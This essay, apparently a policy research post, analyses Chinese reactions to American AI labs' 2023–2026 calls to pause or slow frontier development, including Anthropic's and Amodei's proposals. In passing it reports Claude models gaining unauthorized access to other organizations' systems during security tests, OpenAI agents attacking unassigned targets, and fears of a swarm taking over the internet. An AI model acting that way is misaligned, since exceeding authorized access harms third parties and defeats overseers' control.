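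In July 2024, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, listing it alongside measures on food safety, biosecurity and disaster relief. Sheehan infers from this placement that they meant large-scale dangers to the public rather than politically sensitive content.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which makes such inferences harder. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, warns against assuming that Chinese and Western officials mean the same thing by AI safety. A 2025 standard from China's internet regulator requires developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about losing political control rather than control of an AI system.

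### The 2023 pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories below GPT-4's level could carry on. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, thought Chinese companies were two years behind. If he was right, they could have kept training throughout the pause and cut the American lead by about a quarter.

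Zhou opposed it anyway. Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) quotes him saying that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". Liu's *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry* (2023) reports that he thought language models would bring a new industrial revolution and make countries more competitive, and that China was too far behind to worry about the risks yet. His company was building its own model, so he also had a commercial reason to object.

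His remark echoes "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a party saying that Sheehan often hears from scholars and advisers. This argument differs from the lock-in reading because an official who accepts the saying can believe the Americans are sincere and still refuse to pause, since a backward China seems more dangerous than advanced AI. Fairer terms would persuade such an official only if they let China keep developing.

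State newspapers were friendlier to the letter. China Daily ran *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) as an opinion item, although the photo caption said leading Chinese technology companies did not want a slowdown. *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (Gong, 2023) relayed the letter's warnings in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* found supporters of the letter in mainland China and Hong Kong, and practitioners who said it was spreading fear.

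Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was one Chinese signatory. He told Shen (2023), in an interview for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, that companies were rushing to build large models while few people talked about preventing the risks. He considered a six-month pause necessary but too short, and thought AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

Within a week of the letter, Zeng and his colleagues had surveyed 566 people across China online. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports that 33% supported a six-month pause, 31% opposed it and 30% thought it would have no effect. About 46% of those who worked on large models opposed a pause, but 81% of them wanted compulsory safety rules for every large model used in social services.

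Opponents and doubters mainly argued that large models did more good than harm, that China could govern the technology while developing it, that nobody would really stop, or that people overrated the models. Some dismissed the appeal as "just a show". Respondents could answer in their own words, but the main objections the researchers list do not include protecting an American lead. The sample was far from representative, since 92% of respondents already knew about large models. Zeng had also signed the letter himself.

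### Safety and hegemony

On 18 July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country", evidently the United States, was pursuing "technological hegemony", building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' development. He also expressed concern about AI itself, demanding in the same speech that humanity keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments" (AGORA, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, 2023).

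Xi introduced a fuller official statement that October. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. International Business Times reported that Washington had announced tighter limits on chip sales the day before Xi introduced the initiative. But Zhang had made the same complaint in July, so those limits can't have prompted it.

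The Initiative focuses on access to technology and doesn't portray safety rules as a trick. The government also calls for risk-based testing and for AI that "always remains under human control". ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* argues that Beijing borrowed the language of British and American safety proposals while protecting its own access to AI. China could invoke the principle of equal rights against a freeze that kept it behind, but less easily against a ceiling that applied to everyone.

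Officials later made similar complaints. In December 2024, Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, said that a few countries should not decide how the world governs AI, according to *UN envoy urges equitable AI tech access to bridge North-South divide* (Zhang, 2024). Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Renmin University of China, 2026).

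Some scholars go further and treat security arguments as tools of exclusion. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026) that Washington has increasingly fused AI safety with national security. Xiao gives the example of distillation, a common technique that American policymakers and companies now describe as a security threat, although US companies have used similar methods on one another. Xiao asks how to prevent "security narratives from becoming tools of exclusion". Beijing Review (2026) is harsher and accuses Washington of double standards for citing national security against foreign companies while militarizing AI itself.

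Xiao is not simply hostile to American proposals. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao recommends exchanges on safety testing and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xiao argues that the idea of an AI race makes policymakers see even precautionary measures as strategic moves, and that when trust is this low, well-intentioned offers of cooperation can look like competition too.

The hegemony argument is strongest against rules that would burden China more than the United States, such as a ban on releasing model weights, since many leading Chinese models are open-weight. It is much weaker against a limit on the size of training runs, which would restrict American laboratories first.

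### Anthropic's paper on 2028

Anthropic gave Chinese critics much better material on 14 May 2026, when it published *2028* (2026). ThePrint noted that President Trump was visiting China at the time. The paper urged Washington to tighten chip controls, stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, and promote American AI abroad. It said these measures might "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". CAISI had just estimated the lead at about eight months, so Anthropic wanted to widen it as well as preserve it.

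Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons, arguing that companies in a close race would feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and that a large American lead would make it easier to work with China on safety. But the wish for a lead is much easier to see from Beijing than the concern for safety.

Six days later, *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026) replied in Science and Technology Daily that the company was protecting its business. In June the newspaper published a longer article, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026), which accused Anthropic of belittling Chinese companies to look superior, using political power against competitors, and seeking foreign sales. It added that Anthropic's models reportedly cost two to three times as much to use as comparable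 OpenAI products and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's.

The prices show that Anthropic could profit from restrictions on cheap Chinese models, but they do not show that profit was its motive. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, says Anthropic believes that short-term revenue should not take precedence over American strategic advantage. If Cai is right, profit was at best part of its motive, and Beijing has more to worry about, because Anthropic wants a lead for the United States as well as for itself.

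The word "anxiety" in the newspaper's headline refers to Anthropic's fear of cheaper competitors. This comes close to interpreting restraint as weakness, but the headline doesn't describe a country that can no longer keep up its pace.

In a September 2025 comment on Anthropic's withdrawal from the Chinese market, Science and Technology Daily (2025) also applied the lock-in reading to closed models, saying that American companies kept most of their models closed to preserve "a unilateral technological advantage". A simpler explanation is that customers seldom pay for a model they can run themselves. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that rising training costs make closed models more tempting for Chinese companies too.

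Many Chinese engineers had already lost faith in Anthropic's motives by early 2025, when its CEO, Dario Amodei, defended chip controls in an essay about DeepSeek. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collects reactions from WeChat groups for engineers and investors. One participant wrote, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." Another complained that several American CEOs had stopped caring about technology and started picking sides. Even so, many in these groups thought Amodei was partly right.

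People with no loyalty to Beijing make the same criticism. The American political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter chip controls would undermine the safety cooperation Anthropic wants. He also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. A Chinese official could therefore reject Anthropic's paper without being biased against its source.

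In this paper, Anthropic wanted the United States to adopt AI faster and to slow China down, so it was not offering restraint. Three weeks later it proposed a joint pause, but by then Chinese readers had seen that it wanted the United States to be ahead of China.

### The Fudan analysis of a conditional pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. It wanted the leading laboratories to be able to slow down or pause together, provided they could verify one another's compliance, and said that a laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less.

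Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University examined Anthropic's call for a pause in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), dated 17 June. They first note that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before the call, having just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. They argue that a reputation for safety attracts investors, and that Anthropic's evidence of danger also advertised its products. For instance, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code recently added to the company's software.

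They also note that Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter, that Anthropic made no clear commitment to slow its own work, and that it released two new models five days after its appeal. These facts justify caution but don't establish a commercial motive. Amodei might have thought GPT-4 too weak to justify a pause, and anyone who warns that AI will soon build itself has to show how much it can already do. An actual pause could also hurt a company whose valuation depends on fast growth. But Anthropic would pause only if its competitors did, so it could benefit from the publicity with little risk of that harm.

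The Fudan researchers take the lock-in argument mainly from American critics. They cite Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition to protect its position. They also cite David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who accused the company of seeking rules that would suppress cheaper open-source models. The argument is mostly about Anthropic's lead over other companies, and the researchers add that a pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

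On rivalry between states, the researchers rely more on Anthropic's work for the US government. The company refuses to let its models conduct mass surveillance of Americans or run fully autonomous weapons. The researchers object that these limits mainly protect Americans and do not restrict foreign intelligence work. They cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use its strongest model and design offensive cyber operations. This may be their best argument, because a promise not to spy on Americans gives Chinese officials little reason to feel reassured.

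Their practical objections would apply even if China had proposed the pause. Secret training in a private data centre is harder for inspectors to detect than a missile silo. New models appear every few weeks or months, so the technology could change several times before governments reached an agreement. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers would also fall outside any agreement among the leading laboratories.

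### Models that others cannot use

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. It gave access to about 40 organizations, and in June to about 150, including NATO. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) calls this "an exclusive AI club" and an attempt to preserve technological leadership. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Li concludes from the restricted release that China urgently needs to develop technology it controls itself.

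Withholding Mythos from the public also protected China to some extent, since a release would have helped criminals attack Chinese banks and power grids. But the organizations with access could use it to repair their own software. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos than in all of 2025. Most Chinese organizations had no such help, so the complaint about exclusion is reasonable even if Anthropic's fear of misuse was genuine.

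On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. In the China Daily article *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics and called such controls naive and futile. Chinese readers could easily conflate the government's restriction by nationality with restraint that a company had earlier attributed to caution.

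By late August, critics were attacking Anthropic's character as well as its policies. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, asked how a company that believed it was saving humanity had come to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony" (越界、监控与霸权). The post appeared only weeks before the heads of US laboratories called for a slowdown.

### Sympathetic coverage

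Chinese technology media have responded much more favorably to Western warnings. Calvin Duff's *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) draws on 61 mainland Chinese sources about four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. One of the essays, Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), describes the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. The day after it appeared, AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, published an earnest summary that called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

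Duff found that 85% of the sources took no position for or against the essay they discussed. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, and among sources covering Amodei's essay only 18% did. One financial news provider translated nearly the whole essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and a recruitment company replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Duff thinks writers and editors probably made these changes without instructions from the state.

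The cuts make it hard to tell what the sympathy means. Many readers read about an American worried about AI and never learned that he also wanted to keep China behind. They might have trusted him less if they had read the full essay. Still, the coverage suggests that Chinese readers will take a warning about AI seriously when nobody presents it as part of a contest with China.

### Chinese scientists and officials who share the concern

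Some influential Chinese scientists warned about extreme risks before ChatGPT appeared. Sheehan describes a 2021 paper by Wen Gao of Peking University, who has briefed the Politburo on AI. Gao and his co-authors argued that if AI began improving itself rapidly, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Western researchers in warning of possible human extinction. Yi Zeng signed another statement on extinction risk in 2023, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American organization that wants an international halt to superintelligence.

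Yao, Xue and Zeng are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the association grew out of the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

Sheehan traces how these concerns reached officials. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by 28 countries and the European Union on the dangers of advanced AI. He notes that Beijing might have signed only to keep its place in international negotiations. After the party's July 2024 call for oversight, an article in People's Daily discussed the risks of large models more explicitly. But Sheehan judges that Chinese leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States.

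In his July 2026 speech, Xi referred to AI's "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says this is his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, though he may not mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group says officials treated the safety of the strongest models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and take it more seriously now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. By Lu's account, Zhou's 2023 argument that it was too early for China to worry is becoming harder to defend.

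*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by American and Chinese experts and officials. Wasil and Durgin found fears in both countries about self-improving AI and about systems escaping human control. But they looked specifically for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their results can't show how common those fears are.

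### How common the lock-in reading is

CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* says that pessimistic views of American intentions became more common after Washington began restricting chips, but gives no count. Its example is an article by Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, who argue that AI leadership has become a tool for maintaining American hegemony. Nobody has measured how many Chinese officials, scholars or journalists interpret American restraint as a bid to lock in a lead.

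The available figures don't directly measure how people in China interpret American proposals to slow AI development. The 2023 survey asked whether people supported a pause, not what they thought its American supporters wanted. In Duff's collection, only about nine of the 61 sources took any position on the essay they covered, so open accusations of locking in a lead must have been rare in it. But none of the four essays was an American offer to slow down, and the writers had removed much of the material about rivalry.

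Many Chinese people may reject a slowdown without suspecting American motives. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. That belief is a reason to keep building AI, no matter who proposes a pause.

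## The September 2026 call to slow AI and China's response

The US laboratory employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing asked their government for help and did not ask any company to slow down. Employees can't commit their companies, so a foreign official could learn from the letter what American engineers feared but not what the laboratories would do.

The laboratories then published alarming news about their own models. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) lists some of this news. On 1 September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic employees warned in the same week that AI could lead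 to human extinction.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

In January, Amodei had argued that a slowdown was impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, a French commentary on the essay (Puel, 2026). He now gave two reasons for trying to slow AI. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets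 that nobody had given them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. With current models, he thought even one or two more years could greatly reduce the danger.

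His plan had three steps, which did not have to come in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
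3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and asked governments to require it of competitors. Puel describes this as a modest commitment, but the first unilateral one of its kind by a laboratory. A company that lets evaluators in loses some secrecy but can keep training as fast as before. So in September Anthropic had given up none of its lead, and the slowdown itself was still a proposal.

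### Slowing down and staying ahead

The essay also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also wanted action against chip smuggling and remote use of data centres outside China, and a crackdown on distillation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes him as expecting these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" if governments and companies carried them out well.

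He also promised in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could while keeping their lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited by Chen.

Under that rule, the size of the lead determines how much time the laboratories can spend on safety. CAISI estimated the lead at eight months, so laboratories that paused development while China kept its pace would have to resume before eight months had passed. Controls that extended the lead to 16 months would double that time. Someone who feared both AI and the Chinese government could therefore ask for both the slowdown and the controls in good faith.

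But the extra time would come from holding China back. A Chinese official could believe everything Amodei wrote about the danger and still object that he wanted China to fall behind so that America could be cautious. Amodei did want China to join in the third step, but if the controls had worked, China would be further behind by then.

### The American response

Elon Musk, the head of xAI, replied "Dario is right" within hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Their agreement was more striking because they and Amodei are fierce competitors. On 13 September Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

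President Trump dismissed the call to slow AI. He said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns and that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). On 14 September he said that demands for his administration to intervene were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (Associated Press, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development*, 2026).

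House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Two days later he added that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be held responsible for what they built but also thought it important to stay ahead. Trump and Johnson both accepted some "guardrails", so they objected more to slowing down than to safety measures.

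David Sacks, the former White House AI official, told supporters of the proposal to stop pretending that the companies' motive was "purely altruistic". He called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competitors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

Trump feared that Amodei's plan would help China, while Chinese commentators complained that it would hurt China. Reactive devaluation predicts something like this, since each side tends to see an adversary's gain in the same text. A simpler explanation is that they were objecting to different parts of the plan. Trump objected to the slowdown, and most Chinese critics objected to the chip controls and the wish to stay ahead, so both complaints could be right.

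### The Chinese response

The first Chinese reactions came within two days. Most appeared in the Global Times, which interviewed 11 experts for four articles between 13 and 18 September. The table lists the main responses.

| Speaker | Institution | Date in September 2026 | Reading | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun | Foreign Ministry | 14 | No motive stated | Fearmongering and confrontation disrupt global AI governance |
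| Editorial | Global Times | By 14 | Lock-in | The plan would curb China through technological barriers and shut it out of governance |
| Xiang Ligang | Telecom and technology commentator | 13 | Lock-in | Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the US lead |
| Xiao Qian | Tsinghua University | 13 | Lock-in, mainly for Anthropic | Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic on cost and performance |
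| Xin Qiang | Fudan University | 14 | Lock-in | Washington worries that its lead is narrowing |
| Ma Jihua | Telecom analyst | 16 | Lock-in mixed with weakness | Staying ahead has become harder, so US companies want others to slow down |
| Li Yong | China Association of International Trade | 16 | Lock-in mixed with weakness | Huge investments have not bought an overwhelming lead |
| Zhou Mi | Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation | 16 | Lock-in, out of fear | Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others |
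| Zhang Xiaorong | Cutting-Edge Technology Research Institute | 18 | Lock-in, with a hint of weakness | Leaders want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers |

None of the 11 experts defended Amodei's motives, but this probably reflects the newspaper's choice of experts who fit its story more than it reflects Chinese opinion. In the 2023 survey by Yi Zeng and his colleagues, protecting an American lead was not among the main objections to a pause. Still, some of the experts' views matter. Xiao had recommended exchanges with the United States on safety testing, so a hostile reading from Xiao is worse news for Amodei than one from a regular critic of Washington.

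Several critics granted that the danger was real. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, accused technology companies of exaggerating AI's power in order to raise their valuations, but he also said people should take the long-term risks seriously. Zhou said no country could handle AI's challenges alone. Even the Global Times warned of "loss of control" in its editorial, though it used the danger to argue for including China, saying that shutting the country out of global AI innovation would make mistakes more damaging and loss of control more likely.

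The critics also had different leads in mind. Xiao was talking about Anthropic's position relative to Chinese companies. Liu Dian of Fudan University said established companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests while smaller ones struggled, which would apply to American start-ups as well as Chinese ones. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics came closest to accusing the United States as a whole, saying that the demands revealed a desire to consolidate its technological hegemony. These charges need different evidence, because an agreement that kept small companies out of the market could still leave China's largest laboratories free to catch up.

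### A "face-saving excuse"

Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, paraphrases Li Yong as calling the talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose investments had not produced an overwhelming lead. Li was therefore attributing the call partly to weakness, since such an excuse covers up a failure. But he also said that American companies and politicians saw AI as the key to whether US hegemony could continue, which fits the interpretation that the call was meant to lock in a lead.

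Ma connected the two ideas more directly, telling Qi that when "it gets harder to stay ahead, you want everyone else to slow down". Zhang instead suspected financial weakness. Anthropic was about to go public, and he thought a slowdown could make any drop in revenue growth look like responsible leadership.

These critics think the leader is trying to lock in its lead out of weakness, because it expects to lose its place. American opponents of a slowdown fear a different reading of weakness, in which the rival thinks the leader has to stop and presses for further concessions. Ma did not think anyone was stopping. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. In these interviews, neither he nor Li suggested that Washington would now give way on chips or Taiwan.

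The episode therefore gives almost no support to the claim that slowing AI makes the United States look irresolute. It isn't good evidence against the claim either, because the companies had not yet announced any slowdown and the president had loudly refused to impose one, so Beijing had no concession to exploit.

Qi's and Ma's arguments are in some tension. Qi cites the 2.7% gap from Stanford's index, which depends on an arbitrary scale, to show that the Americans had reason to be anxious. If US models really were barely ahead, a freeze would preserve very little of a lead. Ma's argument works better as a claim about the trend, since a freeze would also keep a leader from being overtaken.

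Qi's larger claim was that the executives who wanted to slow down and the politicians who refused shared the aim of containing China. Qi could cite their own words, since Amodei, Johnson and Trump had all said they wanted to stay ahead of China. The critics therefore had better grounds than Dulles, who came close to the error of treating opposite Soviet acts as proof of the same hostile motive. Qi's inference looks similar, but it fails only if it assumes that the Americans wanted nothing else.

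### Evidence that the companies were not sincere

The Global Times also compared the companies' words with their spending. Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and Amodei's essay came out the day after those plans became public. The company had agreed to buy $35 billion of computing power from Lambda and $45 billion from Nscale, to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month, and to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days before Altman endorsed the call.

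These facts show that the companies expected to keep growing, which Amodei had not denied. He wanted slower progress, and companies also need computing power to serve customers with existing models. His first step would have let outsiders see more of what Anthropic did with its chips. The Global Times also cited a more damaging observation from The Wall Street Journal, that Amodei was urging the industry to slow down while Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

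Much of the Chinese tabloid's case against Amodei came from Americans. It drew on Sacks, Palihapitiya, the BBC and The Atlantic, as well as the Wall Street Journal. Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan had also relied on American critics when Anthropic proposed a joint pause in June. When an executive in the United States calls for restraint, rivals can therefore use his critics' arguments as well as his own. Chinese readers may well find a former White House official more convincing than a tabloid.

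### What Chinese ministries said

Chinese officials were more restrained than the newspaper. At a press conference on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He called on all parties to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. In the remarks quoted, he did not accuse the companies of trying to preserve a lead.

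Global Times articles differ on what Guo was answering. Qi presents Guo's remarks as a response to the slowdown debate, but the newspaper's 18 September article says the question was about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. The word "fearmongering" fits Amodei's argument better. If that was the question, the ministry rejected the description of China as a threat and left the proposal to slow down largely unanswered.

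Stan reports a much harsher official reply, but it is poor evidence of how China's Commerce Ministry judged the call to slow down. According to Stan, the ministry took the essay as new evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI", and the Global Times published its remarks. That would be the clearest case of any ministry interpreting the call as an attempt to lock in a lead. However, the ministry was probably responding to American allegations that Chinese companies had distilled US models on an industrial scale. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), a summary of the Global Times report, describes the ministry as rejecting those allegations. The ministry also accused Washington of politicizing the issue. The Global Times report attributes its attacks on Amodei's motives to Xiang, Xiao and Liu, not to the ministry.

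The Associated Press reports that a top Chinese security official also published an essay on 13 September, accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. This is close to the lock-in charge and carries more authority than a newspaper editorial. However, the essay came out only a day after Amodei's and concerned American conduct in general, so the official may well have written it before Amodei's appeared.

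Guo may have replied mildly to avoid a quarrel before a summit, rather than because officials trusted the companies. Xi was due in Washington ten days later, on 24 September. State newspapers could attack Amodei with little diplomatic risk because he is a private citizen.

### One promise, two audiences

Amodei had to persuade Americans first. Opponents of a slowdown were bound to call it a gift to China, as Leavy did, and he answered them in advance by promising to protect the US lead. But Chinese readers could see that promise in the same essay, and firmer reassurances to Congress gave Beijing less reason to see the slowdown as a sacrifice.

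The promise by itself was compatible with caution. "Without sacrificing" limits what a slowdown may give up, and a frightened leader might accept that limit to get the plan past Congress. Amodei's sentence on widening the lead went further by making a larger lead one of the plan's goals. The Global Times quoted that sentence, and Xiang based his charge of contradiction on it. Strictly, Amodei was not contradicting himself, since a state can try to gain an advantage first and bargain afterwards. But the Soviet Union suspected the United States of doing this with the Baruch Plan, and a rival that expects to bargain from a weaker position later has a reason to refuse now.

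The earlier example with three types of leader shows how much the added measures can matter. The rival began with a probability of 0.2 that the leader was cautious, 0.6 that it sought advantage and 0.2 that it was constrained. A freeze proposal alone did not change those beliefs. But if a cautious leader has a 0.3 chance of proposing a slowdown together with tighter controls on the rival, an advantage-seeker 0.8 and a constrained leader 0.5, then such a proposal raises the rival's belief that the leader seeks advantage to 0.75. Its belief that the leader is cautious falls to 0.09, compared with 0.16 if the leader had simply carried on. On these invented but plausible numbers, Beijing would have been more likely to see caution if Amodei had said nothing.

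The promise did not persuade Trump, who attacked the slowdown as a danger to the American lead. It may have kept other Americans from opposing the plan, but its main visible effect in the first week was that Chinese critics quoted it.

Chinese state media wanted AI safety kept separate from rivalry. Before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, an account that often signals official thinking, set out terms for AI talks with Washington. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes its demand that both sides together draw a "clear distinction" between real security threats and "mere technological competition". Amodei's plan combined safety and competition. Liu made nearly the same complaint when he said that the essay placed AI safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests in a single framework.

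We can't infer from these responses how China would interpret a slowdown without measures against it. The critics were responding to a proposal that combined a slowdown with export controls, and the controls alone could explain all their hostility. The proposal also came from companies. Amodei could not make Washington slow anyone down, and the president, who had that power, had refused to use it. A Chinese official might reasonably have expected the United States to adopt the export controls and ignore the rest.

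### The summit and the new export rule

The two governments stayed in contact during the dispute in the press. Sources told Reuters that American and Chinese officials planned talks in mid-September, before the summit, on the risks of the most advanced AI. During the summer, Chinese officials were reportedly still asking what the agenda would be, partly to decide whom to send.

After Xi and Trump met in Washington, their governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. China thus agreed to cooperate on safety within about two weeks of its state newspaper calling Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook." It could do so without trusting the companies, because a warning about a runaway system is useful to whoever receives it and neither measure requires the lagging side to stay behind. The agreement suggests that suspicion about a slowdown need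 not prevent narrower cooperation, but it is no evidence either way on whether Beijing would accept limits on development.

There has been little follow-up. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that the South China Morning Post found no sign that Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had met again on the subject at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear in early December.

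Washington moved faster on controls. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule extending export controls from chips to the remote use of computing power, according to *從芯片斷供到算力限流，中國AI換軌提速* on the Hong Kong news site 香港新聞網. Amodei had asked for action on remote access in September. The government may have planned the rule long before then, but the sequence fits the suspicion of a Chinese official who had expected the controls without the slowdown.

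### Six weeks without pretraining

The companies did eventually act. On 30 November, in a second essay, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to work such as alignment. On the same day, Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed its internal development, "at a real competitive cost".

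Ma had predicted in September that no company would really slow down, but he was wrong if the two executives were telling the truth. The slowdown they described was also unilateral, and a unilateral act can reveal a motive, whereas the September essay had mostly proposed things for others to do.

Anthropic's six-week delay was still small. It equals about 45% of the American lead by Raschka's count of 93 days, and about 17% by CAISI's estimate of eight months. Both figures are below the 60% threshold that separated a cautious leader from an advantage-seeker in the illustrative model. They also overstate the loss to the United States, because Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model while other American laboratories kept working.

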